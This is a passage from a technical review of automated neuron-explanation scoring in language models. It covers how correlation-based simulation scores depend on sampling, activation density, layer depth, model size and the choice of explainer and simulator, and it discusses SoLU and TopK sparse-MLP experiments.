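Here r_w is the correlation between the real and simulated deviations, and r_b is the correlation between the real and simulated text averages, with longer texts counting for more. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between text averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The score weights agreement within texts by how much the activations vary within texts, and agreement between texts by how much they vary between texts.

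Suppose five of ten excerpts are legal documents, and a neuron is on for 20% of the tokens in those and off everywhere else. The explanation is "legal documents", and the simulator marks every token in the legal excerpts. The simulated values differ only between excerpts, so the first term is zero and η̂ is 1. The excerpt averages are perfectly correlated, so r_b is also 1. The score is therefore η, which is 0.33 here. That is more than twice the average for GPT-2 XL, even though the simulator doesn't predict which tokens in a legal document activate the neuron.

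The simulator should get credit for this, because the neuron is active only in legal documents and knowing that is useful. But the explanation doesn't identify what distinguishes the active 20% of tokens from the other 80%, and no simulator that gives every token in a text the same value can score above η. This ceiling can be higher than real scores, as it was on average for the paper's sample of GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's data.

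When Jev simulated 49 SAE features on windows cut at random positions, its average score was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within texts and 0.045 from between them. The paper also compared Jev with GPT-4 on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, using the same explanations and top-and-random excerpts for both. Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 0.160, but most of its lead (0.027 of 0.037) came from telling excerpts apart, and only the rest came from finding the right tokens within them.

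Comparing two subject models can lead to the same mistake. If one model's neurons respond to topics or languages and the other's respond to particular words, their average scores could be equal even though only the second model's explanations identify which tokens are active. Reporting r_w next to the pooled score would reveal the difference.

### Why broad explanations can score well

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's original project, found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports that an explanation covering every "stop" still gets a high score. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as "biased toward recall" because it rewards covering active tokens more than it penalises covering inactive ones.

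On a large enough random sample, correlation penalizes explanations that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. For a neuron that is rarely active, an explanation that covers all of the active tokens and an equal number of inactive ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so it scores about 0.71. An explanation that covers only half of the active tokens, and no inactive ones, also scores about 0.71. If a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and one "stop" in ten follows those words, an explanation that covers every "stop" scores only about 0.32.

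The broad explanation does far better with top-and-random scoring, because the five random excerpts will probably not contain "stop". A narrow explanation's mistakes are easier to see. If three of the strong excerpts contain "don't stop" and two contain "can't stop", an explanation that mentions only "don't stop" misses two of the five active tokens and scores about 0.77, while the broad one can score close to 1.

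Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether such errors lower an explanation's score on 18 evaluation metrics. They used neurons and other units from image and language models, each with labels marking the inputs that contain the concept it responds to. In one test, they removed a random half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests. Pearson correlation on random inputs fell for over 99% of units in both. On a mixture of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, it fell for 88% of units when labels were missing, but for only 60% when labels were added.

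The failures were concentrated among rarely active units. In one of the paper's simulations, adding extra labels noticeably changed every metric except recall for neurons that were active on more than 10% of inputs. For very rarely active neurons, the metrics that failed the test barely changed. The paper attributes this to imbalance, because metrics such as accuracy work poorly when nearly all inputs lack the concept. Top-and-random sampling also greatly oversamples the top inputs, which makes the correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also cite this bias towards recall as the reason some explanations with very high scores did poorly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

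Switching to ranks, which would limit the influence of very large activations, doesn't help. Spearman correlation on random inputs failed both tests because most of the ranks belong to inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. Its score fell for 64% of units with missing labels and 49% with extra ones. Plain Pearson correlation was also the best metric for separating correct from incorrect explanations of neurons with a known function. It averaged 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for the top-and-random version.

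A larger random sample would solve the problem in principle, but Gao and colleagues consider measuring precision extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. Near misses, such as sentences with "stop" but without "don't" or "can't", would be cheaper. EleutherAI tried taking them from texts that activate similar features. It also acknowledged that detection and fuzzing share the bias, since random counterexamples test precision weakly there too.

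### Consequences for comparing models

A new activation function or architecture often changes how frequently neurons fire and how their activations are distributed. Either change can by itself raise or lower the average score, depending on which texts are used. If neurons fire less often while the simulator's false-alarm rate stays the same, random-only scores fall. Top-and-random scores may hardly fall, and they penalize broad explanations less than before. Both Gao and colleagues and EleutherAI warn that this problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific.

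Small fluctuations around a neuron's resting value can also lower the score. Suppose that a GELU neuron outputs 2 when it is active and otherwise fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. Suppose also that the explanation identifies exactly when the neuron is active and the simulator follows it perfectly. At a density of 5%, the score is 0.99. At 0.1%, it is 0.73, because the fluctuations on thousands of inactive tokens add up to nearly as much variance as the few real activations. Replacing GELU with a function that outputs exactly 0 at rest would raise the score from 0.73 to 1 without changing the explanation. On the top-and-random mixture, which has a density of 1.6%, the same neuron would already score 0.97, so the replacement would raise its score by only 0.03.

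Bills and colleagues report that different activation functions improved explanation scores. The improvement could come from neurons that are easier to understand, from a change in the density or spread of their activations, or from both, and we can't tell which from the average score alone.

One could reply that scores shouldn't be adjusted for density, because a neuron that fires rarely, and only on one specific thing, is close to what people mean by an interpretable neuron. Setting weak and unrelated activations to zero leaves less for an explanation to cover, which helps someone trying to understand the model. If a training method makes neurons more specific and their scores rise, the increase reflects a real improvement, and adjusting for density would hide part of it.

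The work of Gao and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They explained SAE features with Neuron to Graph, a program that looks for the shortest pieces of text that still activate a feature and turns them into patterns of tokens with wildcards. These patterns are much cruder than English explanations, but the method takes little enough compute that they could measure precision as well as recall. Features were generally easiest to explain in autoencoders that had many features and used few of them at a time.

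But rarity doesn't guarantee that a feature means anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active feature per token could reconstruct its input perfectly yet have no interesting structure. A good score doesn't require rarity either. An autoencoder with 2,048 features, 512 active at each token, was also easy to explain on average, because many of its features fired so densely that their token patterns were trivial.

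Comparing units of similar density would separate the two, and one of their experiments nearly does this. They compared autoencoders that use ReLU with autoencoders that set all but the k strongest features at each token to zero. The two kinds had the same number of features and a similar number active at a time, so their average densities were about equal. Explanations for the second kind had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations for the first, and over 0.9 times the precision. A difference in average density can't account for that gain, so it is better evidence for the activation function than a higher average score would be.

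## Measurements on existing models: explainer strength, size, depth and density

OpenAI says that the vast majority of its explanations for GPT-2 XL score poorly, so the average is only about 0.15. Scores also fall from early layers to late ones and as the subject model gets bigger. Atkinson and Feucht write that larger explainers raise the scores slowly, while larger subject models make them "plummet".

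Two existing models usually differ in several ways at once, such as size, depth, training text and activation function, and any of these could affect the score. The models weren't trained to isolate these effects, so their scores don't establish that late neurons are less interpretable than early ones, or that large models are less interpretable than small ones.

### Why late neurons might score lower

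One of OpenAI's baselines helps explain the high scores. It is a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. The prediction for each token in new text uses only that token's stored average, so "bank" gets the same prediction in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI compared its usual explanations with this table and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries.

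If the table predicts a neuron well, the neuron mostly responds to particular words. If GPT-4's explanation does better than the table, it must have captured something about the context. According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing used this comparison to find many of the less trivial neurons, such as ones that respond to similes.

Such neurons seem to be a minority among the high scorers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons in GPT-2 XL are mostly in early layers, and OpenAI found most of its well-explained neurons uninteresting. A model could therefore get a higher average score just by having more neurons that detect single words.

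Late neurons might score lower because each responds to more unrelated triggers. They might also be as orderly as early neurons but follow rules that don't fit in a sentence. OpenAI raises this possibility and adds that some neurons could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Or the explainer might have missed the rule. OpenAI's researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't explain correctly.

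A further reason is that the method describes only the text that activates a neuron, and late neurons are closer to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be making the model capitalise the next word or counting sentences, and the explanation would be the same either way.

This can lower the score as well as leave the explanation incomplete. The simulator reads the text in order, so when it predicts the activation at one token, it hasn't seen the next. If a neuron fires whenever "boat" is about to appear, the simulator can apply that simple rule only as well as it can guess the next word. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to do several unrelated things. In many of those cases, "boat" came next, and the tool had missed the pattern because it looked only at the preceding text.

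### Stronger explainers and simulators

Scores rise somewhat with better explainers, as they should if weak explainers are part of the problem. OpenAI found that the average score increased with the explainer's ability, but that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Larger simulators did better too, although Atkinson and Feucht note that these simulators hadn't reached human performance.

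The format of the explainer's prompt can matter as much as the explainer's capability. OpenAI's prompt puts a number after every token, which makes the text hard to read. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* tested several alternatives on GPT-2 XL. One of them, called Summary, gives the explainer the ordinary text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. Its prompts average 959 tokens, compared with 2,338 for OpenAI's.

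The experiment used 20 neurons from each of the 48 layers when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, and ten from each when it was GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct was the simulator throughout. The average scores were:

| Explainer and prompt | Random neurons | Neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5, Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.121 | 0.228 |
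| GPT-4, Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4 scores 0.025 higher than GPT-3.5 on random neurons, which is several times the standard error. The difference disappears with the Summary prompt, so much of GPT-4's apparently better insight may have come from being better at reading an awkward list of numbers.

In the right-hand column, GPT-3.5 unexpectedly scores higher than GPT-4. This could be partly chance, since the samples differ in size and may contain different neurons. But a weak simulator may also do better with a simple explanation than with a subtle one, in which case improving only the explainer could lower the score. The neurons in this column average less than 0.3, although each had scored above 0.35 with OpenAI's setup. Part of the drop probably comes from selecting them by their past scores, and part from the weaker simulator.

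In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research organisation, changed both the explainer and the simulator. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, treating each neuron's positive and negative directions separately. For example, one neuron's activation is most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on words like "eastern" and "east coast".

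The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on high-scoring descriptions of other neurons. For each direction, it read 10 to 20 of the strongest excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote 25 descriptions. The researchers scored them all and kept the best. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

Generating many descriptions of a neuron and keeping the best one raises its score considerably. Five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08, so a single attempt could have made it look well explained or not explained at all. The description that scored 0.86 listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while others suggested technical terms or mentions of stability. On average, the best score rises quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly, following a power law.

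For the simulator, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output an activation for each token directly. They also scored descriptions with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted in OpenAI's way without any fine-tuning. As a benchmark, one of the researchers wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons from the same excerpts. This expert could see the scores and revise, and made about three attempts per neuron. The average scores on new text were:

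| Who wrote the descriptions | Fine-tuned simulator | Prompted simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions score slightly higher than the expert's, though the explainer had 25 attempts and the expert had three. Replacing the expert with the explainer adds 0.06 or 0.04 to the score. The choice of simulator has a far larger effect, since replacing the prompted simulator with the fine-tuned one adds more than 0.2 for the same neurons and descriptions.

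This extra 0.2 doesn't mean people understand the neurons any better. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a human reader. Their simulator also began as an exact copy of the subject model, so it has its own version of the neuron it has to predict. That neuron is active when the simulator processes a text, and we couldn't tell from the score whether the simulator had learned to use this activity.

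Llama can't be called four times as interpretable as GPT-2 XL based on their scores of 0.61 and 0.15, because the two studies used different explainers, simulators and texts. Transluce also used 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones instead of OpenAI's even mixture, and scored each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Changing only the simulator reduces Llama's score from 0.61 to 0.38, and it's unclear how much of the remaining gap would persist without the other differences.

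### What a fixed explainer controls for

Using the same explainer, simulator, prompts and number of attempts for both subject models avoids this mistake. The comparison can still be unfair, though, because the explainer can suit one model better than the other.

Suppose that model A's neurons respond to particular words, while model B's respond to situations, such as a speaker avoiding a question. A weak explainer and simulator might average 0.30 on model A and 0.10 on model B, while a strong pair might average 0.32 and 0.28. Model A scores higher both times, but most of its 0.20 lead in the first comparison comes from the weakness of the tools, even though both models were treated identically. Repeating the comparison with stronger tools would reveal this, unless they miss the same kinds of patterns.

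The choice of explainer can also favour a model for reasons other than strength. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned different language models to explain what a model's features respond to, which of its internal parts affect its output, and which parts of the input do. For all three, they found evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. If this carries over to neurons, using a Llama explainer for both models would tilt a comparison between Llama and another model in Llama's favour.

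There is some evidence that certain neurons are inherently hard to explain. In Transluce's comparison, the expert's and the automated explainer's descriptions tended to score well or badly on the same neurons, with either simulator. But the same simulator scored both descriptions each time, so a neuron that is hard to simulate would lower both scores even if the descriptions were good.

A test that is easier than simulation should depend less on the strength of the model doing it. EleutherAI argues that smaller and faster models can give reliable detection scores because they only need to judge whole texts. Using detection would reduce the simulator's influence, but a weak explainer would still produce bad descriptions.

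The latest explainers can run experiments on a neuron as well as read a list of examples. Tigges and colleagues used research agents that did this before settling on a description, then tested the descriptions on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model from Alibaba. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

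These are much better descriptions than anyone had in 2023, but 95% isn't comparable with a correlation of 0.15. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, its answers correlate with the truth at 0.90 for a neuron that fires in half of all passages, but at only 0.38 for one that fires in 1% of them.

### Depth

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues found that the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises through the remaining two thirds of the network. They saw the same pattern whether the explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini or a fine-tuned Llama. So the decline with depth in GPT-2 XL isn't a general property of late layers. It could be specific to GPT-2 or to the way OpenAI scored it. The rise in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could also partly reflect the simulator, which was the same for all three explainers.

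Even a single layer's average can hide how scores vary within that layer. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 of Llama, the scores form two groups, one high and one low, so the average falls between them and describes few of the neurons. In most of GPT-2 XL's layers, by contrast, scores cluster near zero.

BERT, an older language model from Google, is a second example of decline. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues that used a method called SASC (Summarize and Score). A language model reads the short word sequences that most activate a unit, summarises what they have in common, and then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is how much more this text activates the unit than unrelated text does, measured in standard deviations of the unit's activity.

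SASC's lower scores in BERT's later layers can't come from a simulator's mistakes, because it has no simulator. The polysemanticity of neurons isn't an obvious explanation either, because the units were features that an earlier study had extracted with a technique similar to a sparse autoencoder. But SASC still bases its summaries on short word sequences, and a late unit that depends on a whole paragraph would be hard to recognise from a few words. The method may therefore be biased against late layers for much the same reason as OpenAI's.

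On artificial functions with a known description, SASC recovered the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% of the time when the researchers restricted the text available to it or added a lot of noise. This makes it less likely that the method is simply bad at explaining. However, the artificial functions measured things like whether a text is about mathematics, which are easier to put into words than much of what a late layer might compute.

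Late layers can also be hard to interpret because of a flaw in the architecture. Cammarata and other researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model from the 2010s. Cammarata reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is a judgement about an image model rather than an automated score, but it is a good reason not to treat the decline in GPT-2 XL as inevitable.

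Depth also makes it difficult to compare models by their plain averages, even if every neuron's score is accurate. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. Suppose that in both models the average score in layer ℓ is

0.30 − 0.006ℓ

The small model would then average 0.26 and the large one 0.15, even though each of the large model's first 12 layers scores the same as the matching layer in the small model. The large model would look far less interpretable only because of its 36 additional layers.

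Suppose instead that the score depends on how far through the network a layer is, so that the middle layers of both models score the same, and so do the last layers. The two averages would then be about equal, but comparing layer 10 with layer 10 would make the large model look better. Which comparison is fair depends on what layers at different depths do. It is safer to plot scores by both layer number and relative depth, or to compare models with the same number of layers.

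### Size

The same problem affects OpenAI's finding about larger subject models. OpenAI suggests that its technique may work poorly on them because later layers are harder to explain. In the example above, the drop in scores with depth produces a large drop with model size, even though no layer's score got worse. Size could still have its own effect, since a larger model can devote neurons to subtler things, which would be harder for a fixed explainer to describe.

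Larger models could also score differently because their neurons are active less often. inneratom-ai found that larger Gemma 3 models need a smaller share of their neurons at each token, and the same pattern appears in Qwen3, OLMo and Granite.

If one treats this share as a rough activation density, Gemma 3's fall from 37.9% to 21.5% would barely change the average score. With an 80% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the correlation would be 0.83 at the first density and 0.85 at the second. However, an average share doesn't show how many neurons in each model activate very rarely, and density affects those neurons' scores much more.

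Human judges provide a check that doesn't depend on an explainer. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports a large experiment in which people tried to interpret units in nine image models. Scaling up the models and their training data hadn't made the units more interpretable, though this may not hold for language models.

### Neurons and optimised directions

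Comparing units within one model avoids many of these problems, because the size, the training text and usually the layer are the same. OpenAI did this by looking for directions in a layer that were easier to explain than its neurons. A direction is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and a neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

The procedure Atkinson and Feucht describe starts with a random direction, generates an explanation for it and simulates its activations. It then holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the weights to increase the correlation. It repeats these steps, beginning with a new explanation for the adjusted direction.

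The adjustment step has a simple mathematical form. Let hₜ be the list of the layer's activations at token t, and d the weights, so that the direction's activation is d · hₜ. If C is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, c is their covariance with the simulated activations, and σₛ is the standard deviation of the simulated activations, then the score is

r(d) = (d · c) / (σₛ √(dᵀ C d))

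When C is invertible, weights proportional to C⁻¹c give the highest score. These are the weights that linear regression would give for predicting the simulated activations from the neurons. The procedure therefore finds the mixture of neurons whose activations best match those GPT-4 simulates from the explanation.

A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and a typical scoring set has 640 tokens, so some weighted mixture of the neurons could match nearly any pattern of simulated activations on those tokens. A high score for such a mixture, or direction, is meaningful only if the direction also scores well on new text.

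In layer 10, the optimised directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random scoring, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of neurons score below the directions' average. But the procedure chose the directions for their scores, while the neurons were not selected this way. Showing that directions are a better way to read the whole layer would require a set of them that accounts for everything the layer does, not just a few that are easy to describe.

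GPT-4 could explain and simulate some units in layer 10 very well, so its limitations can't be the only reason the average neuron there scores so low.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

SAE features come closer to covering a layer because they are trained to reconstruct its activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they scored higher than the alternatives with top-and-random scoring. They also scored higher with random-only scoring, especially in early layers.

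Density complicates this kind of comparison because features are usually active on far fewer tokens than neurons are. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the average neuron was active on 46% of tokens. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, a neuron with that density would score 0.81 on a large random sample, while a feature active on 0.1% of tokens would score only 0.24. Random-only scoring can therefore make features look worse than they are, and top-and-random scoring mostly removes this disadvantage.

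Paulo and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by keeping only the most active neurons at each token and setting the others to zero. Without a rule like this, a yes-or-no test makes little sense for neurons that are rarely exactly zero, because almost no text would count as inactive. SAE features were still much more interpretable than the sparsified neurons.

Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain the features' advantage. However, units can differ in density even when the same number are active at each token. With 50 active units, a layer of 14,336 neurons has an average density of 0.35%, while an SAE with 131,072 features has an average density of 0.04%. Testing each unit on fixed numbers of active and inactive texts reduces the effect of this difference, but a rarer unit may still be easier to describe because it responds to a narrower range of text.

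Setting weak activations to zero also changes the neuron. If those activations matter to the model, the sparse version is easier to explain only because it leaves out part of what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6's mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their neurons at each token. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the weak activations seem to matter little in that model. Removing them might do more damage in an older or smaller model.

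### The renewed case for neurons in 2026

Several papers from 2026 argue that neurons are better units than these comparisons suggest. Most of their evidence doesn't come from explanation scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier results.

Arora and colleagues asked how many units are needed to reproduce a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is", and measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb. They then fixed all units outside a chosen set, or circuit, at their average activations. With a good circuit, the model keeps its preference when the other units are fixed and loses it when the circuit is fixed instead.

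About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. Earlier work on circuits had found neurons much less efficient, but it used the outputs of the MLP layer, which mix the neurons' activations together. Circuits made from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits made from the activations. The researchers also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron matters, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

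None of this required neuron descriptions. Arora and colleagues used Transluce's descriptions only to interpret the circuits they had found. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. Changing the activations of the "Texas" neurons made the model output the capitals of other states, so those labels were useful. But because they picked neurons partly for their clear descriptions, the example can't show how good the descriptions are on average.

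Shone and Dunlap also studied neurons without explanation scores, by looking at what each one adds to the model's output. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect is the same in both cases. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, so interpreting neurons by their outputs may be less sensitive to depth than interpreting them by their inputs.

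In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for practical tasks using the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their outputs. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that the descriptions can be useful alongside other evidence, but their own contribution is hard to isolate.

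Tigges and colleagues relied more on automated tests. Besides running the detection test, they switched neurons off and replaced the missing activations with simulated ones. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also report that stronger activations affect the model more and are easier to describe precisely. If that holds in other models, focusing on strong activations is less misleading than it was for the image model ResNet-50, where weaker activations accounted for most of a neuron's effect.

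Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The two percentages measure different things. The 90% comes from preliminary audits that count a neuron's distinct uses, and closely related uses can count as one. For example, one neuron grew from detecting "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single idea branching out, but a simulator given only the explanation "the letters iy" would miss "do it yourself". The neuron could therefore count as clean in the audit and still get a poor explanation score.

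Not everyone accepts the wider argument. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. This can be true even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

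## Training experiments that change the activation function or architecture

Existing models differ in too many ways for their scores to show what makes neurons readable. A researcher can rule out most of those differences by training two models on the same text and changing only the activation function or the design of the MLP layer. But that change usually causes others. The altered model may predict text less well, its neurons may be active more or less often, and a "neuron" may not have the same role in both models.

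### Softmax linear units

The precedent is older than automated scoring. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of summed inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax gives each neuron a positive share, proportional to the exponential of its input, and the shares add up to 1. GELU acts on each neuron separately, but under SoLU a neuron's activation also depends on the inputs to the others. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so large values suppress small ones. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come through almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A feature is therefore preserved better if the model represents it with one neuron than if it spreads it over many.

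SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored performance by placing a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. They trained models with one to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters at the largest), using the same settings as the baselines. The SoLU models performed like baselines 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. In most cases, this is a difference of about 0.01 in loss, out of a total of 1.6 to 3.

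At each of five model sizes, some of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points. The 25-point gain is nearly three standard errors and appeared at four model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain at 64 layers is only one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent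 concepts too sophisticated for a person to work out in two minutes. If so, SoLU might still have helped in a way the test was too quick to detect.

They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two, so the softmax may not account for all of the improvement. However, its score was only about 12 points from either model's, a difference too small to measure reliably with 60 neurons.

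The LayerNorm also causes a more serious problem, because its output stays the same if all its inputs shrink by the same factor. Take a layer of eight neurons in which four have an input of 4 and the rest have 0. SoLU gives the four an activation of about 0.98 each. If their inputs are 1 instead of 4, their activations are only about 0.18. The LayerNorm normalizes both cases to the same values, 1 for these four neurons and −1 for the others, before applying its learned scale and offset. The model can therefore still spread a feature over many neurons, because the LayerNorm reverses the shrinking by SoLU.

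Elhage and colleagues found signs that the LayerNorm lets the model hide features. One of them took a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in names of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits with the recovery in performance once the LayerNorm was added, which the researchers regard as moderate evidence for superposition.

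Softmax Linear Units evaluated neurons before the LayerNorm, where the hidden features have small activations. An explanation score taken at the same point would also miss those features. Correlation gives little weight to small activations, so SoLU could raise a neuron's score by shrinking its unrelated activations, even though the LayerNorm enlarges them again before the model uses them. Neurons in such a model should therefore be scored both before and after the LayerNorm.

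In a note added later, the researchers say that they have become more pessimistic about their test and now consider it a poor guide for experiments on architecture. A neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many unrelated things when weakly active, particularly if the model's designers were trying to make strong activations easy to interpret. Top-and-random scoring has much the same weakness because it also relies on the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly.

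### OpenAI's sparse activation function

OpenAI applied automated scores to this kind of experiment in 2023. Its announcement reports an improvement with different activation functions but gives no figures. The contribution notes of Bills and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with suggesting "the sparse activation function" and Jeff Wu with running and analysing the experiments.

A sparse activation function outputs 0 on most tokens, and this alone can raise a neuron's score, as in the earlier example of a rarely active GELU neuron. We would need the losses and activation densities of OpenAI's models to know whether their neurons had become easier to understand.

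### Keeping only the strongest neurons

A stricter approach is to fix the number of neurons that can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* applies it to a five-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

where V_in and V_out hold the input and output weights, and TopK keeps the K largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero. A LayerNorm can enlarge the small activations that SoLU leaves behind, but no later step can recover an activation that is exactly zero.

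The residual stream has 256 dimensions, and each MLP layer has M times as many neurons. The researchers trained 35 models, one for every combination of seven widths (M from 1 to 64) and five settings of K, the limit on how many neurons in a layer can be active at each token (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Their main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active at each token, an average density of 0.1%.

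The researchers scored each model on 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini described the texts that activated each neuron most, then used only that description to classify 20 new examples as activating the neuron or not. Ten of the examples did not activate the neuron, and the researchers sampled the other ten with probability proportional to how strongly they activated it. The score is the share of correct answers. It is close to a detection score, so it isn't comparable with the correlations in other experiments.

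| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width as the sparse model) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The gap is far too large to come from the choice of 100 neurons. The researchers also read the activations of 20 random neurons in the sparse model and found a recognisable concept in each. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud noises.

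Width seems to help a little even without the gate. The dense models' scores rise from 0.565 to 0.667 as width increases, although the intervals of neighbouring models overlap. This rise would be expected if narrow layers force features to share neurons.

The price of sparsity here is mostly extra neurons. Across the 35 models, the loss approximately follows

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels out that increase. The main model, which is sparse, has a loss of 1.466 with 40,960 neurons, and a dense model reaches the same loss with 5,120. The average score doesn't reflect the extra work of reading eight times as many neurons. It also doesn't reflect dead neurons, which almost never fire and so can't supply ten active examples. Dead neurons make up 3.5% of the main model but 22.9% of the model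 with M = 64 and K = 8, even though the researchers reset nearly inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps.

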